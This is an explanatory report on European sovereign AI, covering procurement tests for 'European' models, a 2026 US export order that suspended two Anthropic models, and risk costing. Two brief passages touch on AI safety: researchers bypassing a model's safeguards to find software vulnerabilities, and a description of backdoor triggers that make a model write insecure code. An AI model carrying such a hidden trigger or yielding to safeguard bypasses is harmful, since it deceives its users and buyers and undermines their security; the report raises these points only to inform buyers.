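# Sovereign AI in Europe: whether EU rules and public purchasing favour European-trained models

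## What sovereign AI means and when a model counts as European

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state or region can use, control and keep running without the consent of foreign firms or governments. In the European Union, sovereign AI has become largely a question of purchasing. Three cloud companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission wants public bodies to use their buying power to reduce that dependence. The Act is still a proposal, put forward on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress.

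Whether such rules favour European models depends on what makes a model European. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer produces by training on data. It is used to generate text, code or images. A company in Paris can train one on rented computers abroad, raise money from American investors and sell the result through an American cloud. Where a model was trained, who controls its supplier and where it runs are separate facts that are easy to confuse.

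### Where the term came from and who promotes it

The idea behind sovereign AI predates the term. Discussions of internet sovereignty began in China in the 2000s and 2010s, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race*. China more often uses the term "cyber sovereignty", while the EU and its member states prefer "digital sovereignty". DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) warns that the two terms have vastly different implications for policy. Dale's *Sovereign AI in 2025* (2025) says the idea that nations should have their own AI gained prominence around 2020, mostly in European debates about digital sovereignty and data protection.

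The phrase "sovereign AI" came later. Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, collected all 485 articles containing the phrase that had appeared in a large news database by April 2025. The earliest was published on WalesOnline on 22 February 2023, though officials or companies may have used the phrase privately before then. It then spread to the press in India, South Korea, Germany, Australia and France. Jang found that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, played a central role in making the phrase common.

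Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised the idea of sovereign AI on an earnings call in November 2023. Soon afterwards, he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO* on the company's blog. NVIDIA's *What Is Sovereign AI?* ties the concept to "AI factories", the company's name for data centres built for AI work. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* said Huang had begun "peddling" the idea. In June 2025 Huang toured London, Paris and Berlin, announcing a string of projects and partnerships. InnovationAus' *Nvidia's pitch for 'sovereign AI' starts to resonate outside US* attributed the warmer reception to European unease about a handful of American technology companies and about President Trump.

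Nvidia describes sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines this wording at length. The definition suits Nvidia's commercial interest because it doesn't list chips, so a country can meet it using Nvidia's processors. Jang found that roughly this has happened, with governments speaking of autonomy while the chips, the software that coordinates them and the licences stayed under American control.

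American cloud and model companies also market their products as sovereign. Amazon and Microsoft each offer a "sovereign cloud" for the EU, and in 2025 OpenAI launched an initiative called OpenAI for Countries, whose Norwegian data centre project explicitly invokes sovereign AI. At a cloud summit that year, the French digital minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing". Yew and colleagues share this suspicion because the American firm often keeps the practical ability to cut off service.

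European developers use the term "sovereign AI" against those American firms. Mistral, the Paris company that is the best-known European model developer, heads its website *#1 in Sovereign AI*. Domyn, an Italian developer, argues for being able to build models and "not merely license" them. The political demand comes from European institutions. In its resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, the European Parliament expressed concern about excessive dependence on non-European companies in cloud infrastructure, semiconductors, AI and cybersecurity.

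### How the meanings differ

All these promoters want different things, so it is no surprise that they mean different things. Yew and colleagues sort the meanings with four categories from the political scientist Stephen Krasner:

- *Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. For AI that mostly means data, and it leads to rules about keeping data inside the EU.
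- *Domestic sovereignty* is effective control inside the state, including over the infrastructure that public services run on.
- *Westphalian sovereignty* is the exclusion of outside powers from a country's affairs. South Korea's interest in a national model grew partly after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position.
- *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states, which governments pursue through alliances and shared AI projects.

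An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt serves the first of these aims fairly well and the third hardly at all. A cloud company and a government can therefore both use the word "sovereign" in good faith and still disagree about whether it applies to a given product.

Definitions also differ in how much independence they require. Dale defines sovereignty strictly, as control over the full life cycle of AI, from data collection and training to deployment, without dependence on foreign platforms. Dale concludes that China is arguably the only sovereign nation by that standard, though the United States is sovereign in practice because it can put pressure on the foreign suppliers it needs. No European country comes close to meeting the standard. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, uses a less strict definition. The Parliament's briefing quotes it as defining EU digital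 sovereignty as "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected to global networks".

Much recent writing accepts the weaker standard. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, diversifies its suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching possible. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a scale from full domestic control to managed reliance on foreign providers. It also cites Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which distinguishes data sovereignty (jurisdiction over personal and government data) from cloud sovereignty (where a service runs and who has access to it). A buyer can have both and still run a model that only a foreign company knows how to make.

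*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe what a system does, make decisions about it and carry them out). A ministry might own its servers but have no staff who can restart the model. Public buyers tend to ask about legal sovereignty in tenders because documents can prove it.

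### The layers a buyer depends on

*Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the subject into four pillars, which are data, computing power, models and norms. A buyer needs a more detailed breakdown, because each of the following layers can come from a different supplier in a different country.

**Chips.** Dale estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the world market for AI processors. Nvidia designs the processors, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. This gives Europe one strong position in the supply chain, but it does not help a European buyer who needs processors this year.

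**Data centres** are the buildings, power supply and networks around the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 65% of the world cloud market in 2024. According to the Commission, EU providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since.

**Training data.** The text, images and code a model is trained on determine which languages it handles well and which facts and viewpoints it learns. Many developers publish little about this data, so buyers often cannot check it.

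**Base model and fine-tuning.** A base model is the result of the first, expensive training run, which can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adapts it to uses such as answering questions about Dutch tax law or following a hospital's report format, at far lower cost. Most of a model's abilities come from the base model. A company that fine-tunes another developer's base model makes it more useful, but might not be able to train a new one if that developer stopped releasing them.

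Hosting means running the finished model on particular machines. Operation is the daily work of applying updates and security fixes, managing user accounts, and deciding whether to suspend a customer. A European company can own the data centre while an American one controls administrator access, or the other way round.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that a weakness in any layer limits control over every layer above it. This is true but incomplete, because the layers fail at very different speeds. If a foreign operator suspends an account, the service stops the same day. If a foreign government bans chip exports, chips already installed keep working, and problems start when they wear out or demand grows. If a foreign developer withdraws an open model, existing copies stay in place. For a buyer worried about sudden interruption, who operates the service therefore matters more than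 who supplies the chips, although chips get more political attention.

### How a buyer obtains a model

The way of buying decides which of these layers the buyer can change later. There are three common routes.

With *remote access*, the model stays on the supplier's machines and the buyer sends questions to it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) describes the API as the way businesses use proprietary models such as Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini without building them. The buyer needs no hardware, but the supplier controls the model, the hosting and the operation, and can change the model or the price within the terms of the contract.

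With *downloaded weights*, the buyer copies the parameters of an open-weight model and runs them on machines it chooses. Mistral released a model this way in October 2026, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presented the release as a way for companies to gain control over their cybersecurity. The buyer must then find hardware and staff. As the Parliament's briefing points out, deployment takes less computing power than training, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, though a large one needs powerful servers or a cloud. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy on the buyer's own machines, but some open-weight licences restrict commercial or large-scale use.

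The third route is *built-in software*, where a public body buys an office suite, case-management system or translation tool that contains a model. The buyer also gets a base model this way, often without asking about it. It may not know which model it is paying for, and the software company may replace the model between versions.

One developer can offer its models through several routes at once. Mistral reports in its August 2026 company post, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, that most of its customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments. It also sells remote access, with a choice of processing in Europe or the United States, and still offers its models through partners. A ministry that uses Mistral could therefore be running the model on its own server or through an account with an American cloud company.

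### How a public tender works

A private company can choose a model for any reason. A *contracting authority*, meaning a ministry, city, hospital or other public body that falls under EU procurement rules, has to run a competition for contracts above certain values. For example, a ministry that wants an assistant to summarise case files has to run one if the contract is above the relevant value. Directive 2014/24/EU sets the main rules.

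The ministry first publishes a *specification*, which describes what it is buying, including the languages, accuracy and security it requires and perhaps a maximum response time. The ministry rejects any offer that misses a minimum requirement, however low the price. It also checks the bidders. *Exclusion* removes a company for reasons such as a conviction for corruption or unpaid taxes, and *selection* tests whether it has the finances and experience to do the work. Separate rules on access may decide whether companies from a given country can take part.

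The ministry then scores the remaining bids on *award criteria*, such as price or quality, and the bid with the most points wins. The criteria must concern the subject of the contract, and the ministry must announce them in advance so that it cannot add a preference for French software after seeing the bids.

The *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the EU's AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, separate the minimum requirements for the facilities from the rules on who may submit a tender. The part on who may submit a tender covers sanctions, access to procurement and eligibility.

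A preference for European AI can enter at any of these stages, and its effect varies greatly between them. A minimum requirement eliminates every bid that fails it. An award criterion worth 5 points out of 100 can change the winner only when the leading bids are within 5 points of each other on everything else. In either case, the ministry must be able to prove which bids meet the preference.

### Five tests of a European model

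EU law offers no definition to help with that proof. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates safety and fundamental rights and "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", in the Commission's words. Article 32 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act comes closer, as it would have contracting authorities reward bidders for, among other things, using "models or other technology developed in the Union". But Article 2, which defines terms such as AI systems, frontier AI and AI agents, does not define a European model or "developed in the Union". Five tests could fill the gap, and EU bodies have already used most of them at least once.

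A model can be judged by its **place of training**, the location of the machines used for the main training run. The EU applied this test in its Large AI Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for model developers. According to a summary by MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, entrants had to use the supercomputer LUMI, in Finland, or Leonardo, in Italy. The test rewards investment in European computing and is easy to check when the training is logged on a public supercomputer. When a private developer rents capacity in several countries, the buyer has to rely largely on the developer's word.

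The **developer's seat** is where the company or institute that made the model is established. According to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, the same contest required entrants to be small or medium-sized firms with their seat in a member state. Anyone can check a firm's seat in a company register in minutes. But this is also the easiest test to satisfy on paper, because a foreign group can set up a subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg.

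**Ownership and control** is meant to catch that subsidiary. The test is whether a foreign state or company has decisive influence over the supplier, usually called third-country control. In March 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics reports, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies called for the Act to adopt ownership and "effective control" requirements like those of the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research. The Commission's June proposal takes its definition of "control" from the regulation behind that fund, which defines it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a legal entity, directly or through intermediaries, but Article 32, which mentions models, does not use the term.

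The EU's newer contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, considers both where a company is based and who controls it. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* states that industrial participants must be "EU-established and EU-controlled". The European Commission's *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes the aim as "sovereign, large-scale European AI models". The winner must train a model of at least 400 billion parameters on European supercomputers and release the weights. Few existing products would satisfy all of these conditions, so they suit a prize for one new model better than a routine purchase.

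**Origin of the base model** means who carried out the first training run. The earlier contest also had a rule on this, requiring a model "trained from scratch" with at least 30 billion parameters. Without such a rule, a firm could download an American or Chinese model, adjust it for a few days and enter it as European. The origin is harder to judge when developers continue training an existing model on a very large amount of new data, because there is no agreed threshold at which the result becomes theirs.

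The **place of hosting** criterion covers where the finished model runs and where the buyer's data goes. This is the criterion sellers advertise most, since they can meet it by choosing a data centre. Mistral's regional service processes data in the region the customer selects, but allows limited transfers to subcontractors that may be outside it.

Here, "European-trained" means that a developer based in Europe carried out the model's main training. This definition combines the tests of seat and base-model origin. It applies regardless of where the training computers were located, who owns the developer or where the model runs.

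### Five cases

The table applies each test to five products a European buyer might come across. "Yes" means the product counts as belonging to the EU under that test.

| Case | Place of training | Developer's seat | Ownership and control | Origin of base model | Place of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral model on a US-owned cloud | Unclear unless Mistral names the site | Yes | Cloud company: no. Developer: depends on shareholders' rights | Yes | Yes, if the buyer selects an EU data centre |
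| US model sold through a European partner | Usually no | No (the seller: yes) | Developer: no. Seller: yes, if EU-owned | No | Yes, if the partner runs it in the EU |
| Chinese open-weight model, fine-tuned and hosted in the EU | Base model: usually no. Fine-tuning: yes | No (the fine-tuner: yes) | Original developer: no. Fine-tuner and host: yes, if EU-owned | No | Yes |
| Apertus | No: Switzerland | No: Switzerland | No: Swiss public institutions | No: Switzerland | Yes, if the buyer runs it in the EU |
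| EU-trained model with US chips and US investors | Yes | Yes, if the developer is based there | Depends on investors' rights | Yes | Yes, if the buyer runs it in the EU |

All five products, including the American one, can pass in the hosting column, so a buyer who asks only for hosting in the EU has expressed no preference about who made the model. In the column for base-model origin, only two products pass outright, and the other three fail wherever they run.

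The result is oddest for Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it from scratch on the centre's machines in Lugano and published the weights, training data and methods. Few models are as open to inspection, and most people would call it European. But Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area, the wider single market that includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so Apertus counts as foreign under a strict reading of four of the five tests. If "European" origin in a tender refers to the continent, Apertus passes those four.

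Mistral's platform now hosts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, under the same regional controls and service commitments as its own models. A buyer signs a contract with a French company and can have the processing done in Europe. Tests based on the seller and the server's location would approve this service and could reject a Swiss university's model offered by its makers. Whether that is absurd depends on what the buyer fears. Z.ai cannot switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's machines, so continuity of service is reasonably safe. But the content of the training data and the ability to produce a successor remain in China.

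The American model sold through a European partner raises the reverse problem. The contract, the invoice and perhaps the servers are European, but if the partner only passes requests on to the developer, the developer can still end the service. The risk is lower if the partner runs a full copy of the model itself, but the buyer should still ask what happens to that copy if the agreement between the two companies ends.

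Whether the Mistral model counts as European depends partly on how it is delivered. On an American cloud, it relies on the American operator, but a ministry can remove that dependence by running the same weights on its own servers. Part of what people call a model's nationality is therefore set by the terms of the purchase, which a list of approved European models cannot capture.

The influence of American investors is the hardest item to judge from outside. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, from European, Asian and American sources, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026). At that price the whole round bought at most about a seventh of the company, and the American investors' part was smaller. A stake of that size does not normally bring decisive influence, but earlier investors also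 hold shares, and a shareholder agreement can give a small holder a veto over a sale or a change of strategy. To apply the control test properly, a buyer has to ask for those agreements as well as check the shareholders' nationalities.

None of the five tests covers chips, so the American chips in the last case do not affect its results. Adding a sixth column for chips would change little, because Apertus, like most Western models, was trained on Nvidia processors. Any test that required European AI chips would currently leave a buyer with almost no models to choose from.

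If Parliament and the member states adopt Article 32 as the Commission wrote it, each contracting authority will have to decide what "developed in the Union" covers. One city could give points to a Chinese model fine-tuned by a firm in Lyon because it counts fine-tuning as development, while another could give points only if the base model came from an EU developer. Both readings would be reasonable, and a losing bidder would have grounds to challenge either decision.

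## Deciding whether a domestically trained model is worth having

A buyer who insists on a European-trained model usually pays more or accepts weaker performance, so the reasons for insisting matter. Supporters of European training give six main ones. A foreign government could cut off access to a model. Foreign authorities could obtain European data. Foreign models may handle European languages and cultures badly, and they may contain hidden flaws or a political slant. Training its own models would also give Europe industry and skills, and perhaps bargaining power. Hosting in Europe, using open weights or adding a second supplier would address some of these worries more cheaply.

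The first reason was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US government forced an American developer to withdraw two models that customers were using.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

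The US government did not publish the order, but Reuters obtained the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

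In *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, Nachez reports conflicting accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or remove the model, and that the company refused. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on whether the law covers remote use, since a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights.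 This doubt did not help customers on 12 June, because Anthropic complied with the directive that evening.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

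### What European customers lost

European customers had Fable 5 for three days, then lost it for 19. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout. Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, writes that the withheld technology is part of the daily operations of hundreds of thousands of businesses. That may be true of Anthropic's models in general, since the company reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, but it is very unlikely to be true of Fable 5, which had been released only that Tuesday.

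Even the most alarmed politicians described only early trials. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals "piloting" it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. Most pilots can wait three weeks, but an order covering every Anthropic model would have been more disruptive, and the legal theory behind the June order did not rule one out.

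The longer loss of access was to Mythos 5, which few Europeans ever had. European institutions had already spent weeks asking for the preview version that Anthropic launched in April. The Next Web reports that finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, started testing Mythos 5 only about three months after Anthropic had granted it access, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The export order explains only part of that delay, because the two sides also spent months negotiating the terms. A developer can withhold a model from European users without any government involvement.

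### Loss of access by foreign decision

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the withdrawal a "further illustration" of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, according to Jones (2026), in *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. French politicians from several parties agreed, and some called for building on Mistral. Nine days before the order, the Commission had already warned, in the memorandum to its proposed Act, that unilateral decisions by actors in other countries could disrupt services in Europe.

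But a European-trained model is only one of the possible protections, and the June order tested the others as well.

Hosting in Europe did not protect customers from the cut-off. Amazon's cloud, which offers Anthropic's models, removed both models in every region, so a customer served from Frankfurt lost access along with one in Ohio. European hosting protects against a cut-off only if the host holds a copy of the model and doesn't have to obey the government that orders the cut-off.

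A second supplier would have worked, though its nationality matters. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and that customers needed US government clearance to use it. About 20 organisations got access at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the end of that restriction on 8 July. Nobody lost a model they already had, so a standby contract with OpenAI would still have been useful in June. But both leading American developers had to restrict their newest models in the same month at the request of the same government, so a buyer with contracts at both has less protection than the number of contracts suggests.

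Open weights offered the most complete protection. The day after the order, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, advertising access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see both this release and a model from the city of Rio de Janeiro, built on the Chinese model Qwen, as deliberate responses. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications because open ones carry relatively little risk. The article also quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who said it is "never a good idea to have one option".

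American open-weight models can serve the same purpose. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that even the Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration said in 2025 it would rescind, exempted weights that anyone can download. A later government could decide to restrict them. Kaltheuner summarises a scenario in which Washington and Beijing both ban open models, and Europe's own are too far behind to rely on. Europe would then get no newer models to replace the copies it already had. In that scenario, and perhaps only in that one, Europe would have to train its own models to keep access to good ones.

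The best reply to the whole argument is that another cut-off is unlikely. Dezernat Zukunft's *Europe's AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the American labs' business model depends on the European market. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* adds that heavy European use makes restrictions less likely because they would cost American companies more, and cites Nvidia's lobbying to keep selling chips to China. Anthropic's commercial interest did not stop the US government from issuing the June order, though it may help explain why the controls ended within three weeks. The research firm Gartner warned that such interventions would probably recur. The government has since completed a framework for releasing frontier models but has not published it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary"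 in name only.

### Foreign access to data

The main law behind this worry is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. It allows American authorities with a valid warrant or order to obtain data from a service provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the provider stores it, including in a data centre in Frankfurt. The Commission says more generally in its memorandum that the large cloud companies are subject to foreign data-access laws that may conflict with EU fundamental rights. It believes the problem remains despite the Data Privacy Framework, an EU–US arrangement for transferring personal data.

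The data an AI buyer exposes are the prompts, uploaded documents, answers and logs. With remote access, the supplier can keep these for some time. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Whether the CLOUD Act reaches a buyer's data does not depend on where the model was trained. A buyer that runs a Mistral model on an American cloud leaves its data with a company that the Act covers. A Dutch hospital that runs an American open-weight model on its own servers avoids this, because the developer never receives the data. The Act is therefore a reason to choose the host and operator carefully, but hardly a reason to choose a European-trained model.

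Even a European host gives less protection than its advertising may suggest. An Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, a French company and one of Europe's best-known sovereign cloud providers, to disclose subscriber data on servers in France, Britain and Australia. Raconteur reports that the court relied on the company's "virtual presence" in Canada and saw little risk that France would enforce its law against such disclosures. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) concludes from the case that "legal sovereignty is not legal immunity". That is right, but the case concerned a company doing business in Canada. A European host with no business in North America gives courts there much less basis for such an order, so a buyer should ask where a host operates as well as where it is headquartered.

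### Language and culture

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's cultural and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Part of the worry in Europe is that foreign developers focus mostly on large markets, and that a model trained mainly on English text may write poor Latvian or treat American institutions as the norm. Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* recommends training both large general models and smaller specialised ones in Europe to serve diverse public purposes.

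A buyer can test how well a model handles the local language. A ministry can give competing models a few hundred of its own documents and have native speakers mark the answers. If an American model writes the best Latvian, the language argument favours it. If no model is good enough, it may be sufficient to train a foreign open-weight model further on local text. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore builds its national model on Qwen, even though few countries have more reason to care about regional languages that large developers neglect.

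The case for European training is stronger for the smallest languages. Commercial developers have little reason to collect text in Maltese, and a foreign base model may have learned too little of the language for later training to make up the difference. Even then, the shortage is of text, which a public body can collect and publish for every developer to use.

### Hidden flaws and political slant

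A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, write insecure code. A buyer can't find such a trigger by reading the weights as a programmer would read source code, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to contain the phrase. A model's slant is easier to notice than a hidden trigger. Chinese developers must pass a state security assessment, shaped partly by China's content rules, before offering a model to the public. American developers' choices about what a model should refuse or assume don't always suit a European public body.

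France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says in *Dependence Day?* that the retreat from open source undermines independent audits of models and access to training data. This is an argument for open models, and European models are not necessarily open. A closed French model is harder to inspect than Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers published its data and methods.

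For most purchases, open weights and careful testing are reasonable safeguards, especially if the buyer keeps the model away from sensitive systems. But testing can't prove that a model has no hidden trigger, so a defence ministry may have to rely on who made the model and whether a court could hold them responsible. For such a buyer, the model's origin matters in itself. Of an individual buyer's reasons for wanting a European-trained model, this is the hardest to satisfy another way, though it applies to a small part of public purchasing.

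### Industry, skills and bargaining power

*EU AI*, an essay from June 2026, makes the industrial argument: "You cannot rent a substrate and call it sovereignty." It calls the plan to focus on building applications on other people's models "a comfortable lie". It argues that Europe never built a dense market of AI labs and now depends on Chinese models. People learn to train large models by training them, and fine-tuning a foreign model teaches only part of the skill. Engineers who have trained large models also start companies and teach others.

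Opponents accept that Europe needs AI skills but would spend the money elsewhere. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, say that countries outside the United States and China can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Dezernat Zukunft favours spreading the use of AI and building on Europe's strength in lithography machines. If AI resembles electricity, most of the gain goes to those who use it well, and owning the models matters less. If the owners of the best models can keep the gain or move into their customers' markets, the essay has the better case. Nobody can yet say which will happen.

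Unlike the worry about data, the industrial argument requires training in Europe. But that doesn't mean a particular hospital should pay for it, because the hospital would bear the extra cost while most of the benefit would go to other firms and future engineers. This is the usual argument for a subsidy or a publicly funded research programme. It supports a preference in tenders only if public purchasing would develop the industry more cheaply than those would.

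Leicht has argued both sides of whether countries need their own frontier models for bargaining power. He earlier warned against building them "at all costs" and preferred combining weaker home-grown models with varied import deals. In an interview with Reed, however, he proposes that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. He fears that countries without such models would have no economic leverage against a dominant power that wanted, for instance, a military base on their land.

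The blogger guywj replies that the same allies could pool their control over supply-chain chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. Either coalition could collapse if Washington dealt with its members one by one, but the bargaining coalition would cost far less. Researchers at VUB, a Brussels university, want an agreement with the United States that includes guaranteed access, models running in Europe and emergency rules that do not abruptly exclude allies. Europe would still need leverage to back such an agreement. Even a merely adequate domestic model would help, because a threat to cut off access is weaker if Europe can manage without American models.

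A Lawfare essay proposes a middle course in which Europe would keep the people, data and shared computers needed to build a model quickly, and agree in advance what kind of disruption would trigger the work. Europe would not need a model of its own in the meantime, but a team that never trains a large model may not be able to do so in an emergency.

### The case against

The strongest models are very expensive to build. Silicon Continent points out that Meta is spending $125 billion on chips this year and has not caught up with the leaders. Mistral's September 2026 funding round raised €3 billion in total. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) judged that matching the large American computing centres was too expensive for EU budgets, and that European developers had too few business customers to recover the cost of training. A smaller model for translation or document search costs a tiny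 fraction of what a frontier model does, and is enough for much public work.

Cheaper models are usually weaker. Mistral still trails its American rivals at the frontier, according to Birchall, though the gap depends on the task. A buyer who chooses a weaker model to avoid a cut-off goes without the better one every working day, while Fable 5's users went without theirs for 19 days. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 43% of respondents said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

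National projects also repeat one another's work. Spain has ALIA, Germany has Teuken, and a European consortium is developing OpenEuroLLM. Each needs its own team and training budget. Open Future supports these projects but wants governments to coordinate them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four workable strategies, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower and using AI from several countries.

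Training models in Europe would still leave it dependent on American chips. The VUB researchers argue that a government willing to reserve its best AI for Americans would be unlikely to sell others the chips to train a rival. Even without an export ban, the chip shortage raises costs. Raconteur reports that contract prices for rented AI processors rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in 2026. Dependence on American chips is a strong objection to claims of full independence, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge calls an illusion, but a weaker objection to the narrower aim of keeping a service running on chips already installed.

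The last drawback is possible retaliation. Non-EU companies and groups call the proposed Act discriminatory, according to the Parliament's briefing, which also notes growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Raconteur argues that cloud policies framed around sovereignty work as a "de facto tariff" on American providers. The Act is still a proposal, so retaliation against it is only a forecast. The risk also comes from EU-wide rules, whether or not trade agreements permit them, and Washington would have little reason to object to one city choosing Mistral on price and quality.

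### Putting a price on the risk

A buyer can turn the argument about access into a rough sum. The following example is invented.

A hospital group uses an American model to draft letters and summarise patient files. It estimates a 5% chance each year of losing access, which would cause €8 million in damage, so its expected loss is €0.4 million a year. A standby contract with another supplier would cost €0.1 million a year and cut the damage to €2 million, which reduces the expected loss to €0.1 million. The contract and the remaining expected loss total €0.2 million a year. A European model that removed the risk entirely would therefore be worth at most €0.2 million a year more than the American one. If the group ignored the standby option, it would overestimate that figure at €0.4 million.

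The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Yearly chance of losing access | Expected cost without protection | Expected cost with standby contract | Most that a risk-free European model is worth in extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.08 million | €0.12 million | €0.08 million |
| 5% | €0.40 million | €0.20 million | €0.20 million |
| 10% | €0.80 million | €0.30 million | €0.30 million |
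| 25% | €2.00 million | €0.60 million | €0.60 million |

If the probability is below about 1.7%, the standby contract costs more than it saves, and the group's best option is to accept the risk. Above that, each additional percentage point adds €20,000 a year to the European model's value, compared with €80,000 if there were no standby option.

The extra cost has to include poorer performance. If correcting the European model's drafts takes €0.3 million of staff time a year, then at 5% the model would have to be €0.1 million cheaper than the American one to break even. The European supplier could also fail or change hands. A 1% yearly chance of either, causing the same €8 million in damage, lowers the model's value from €0.2 million to €0.12 million.

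The European model is worth more if the standby supplier is also American and half of all cut-offs hit both companies at once. The average damage is then €5 million, and the yearly total with standby rises to €0.35 million, so the European model is worth up to that much extra. A standby copy of an open-weight model on the group's own servers would bring that figure back down.

One withdrawal is too little evidence for a firm probability, but it suggests that the risk varies between models. The June order affected two models in their first week but no older ones. A hospital group that runs last year's model could reasonably assume a lower probability than a security agency that needs the newest one.

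## Comparing the European-trained models on offer

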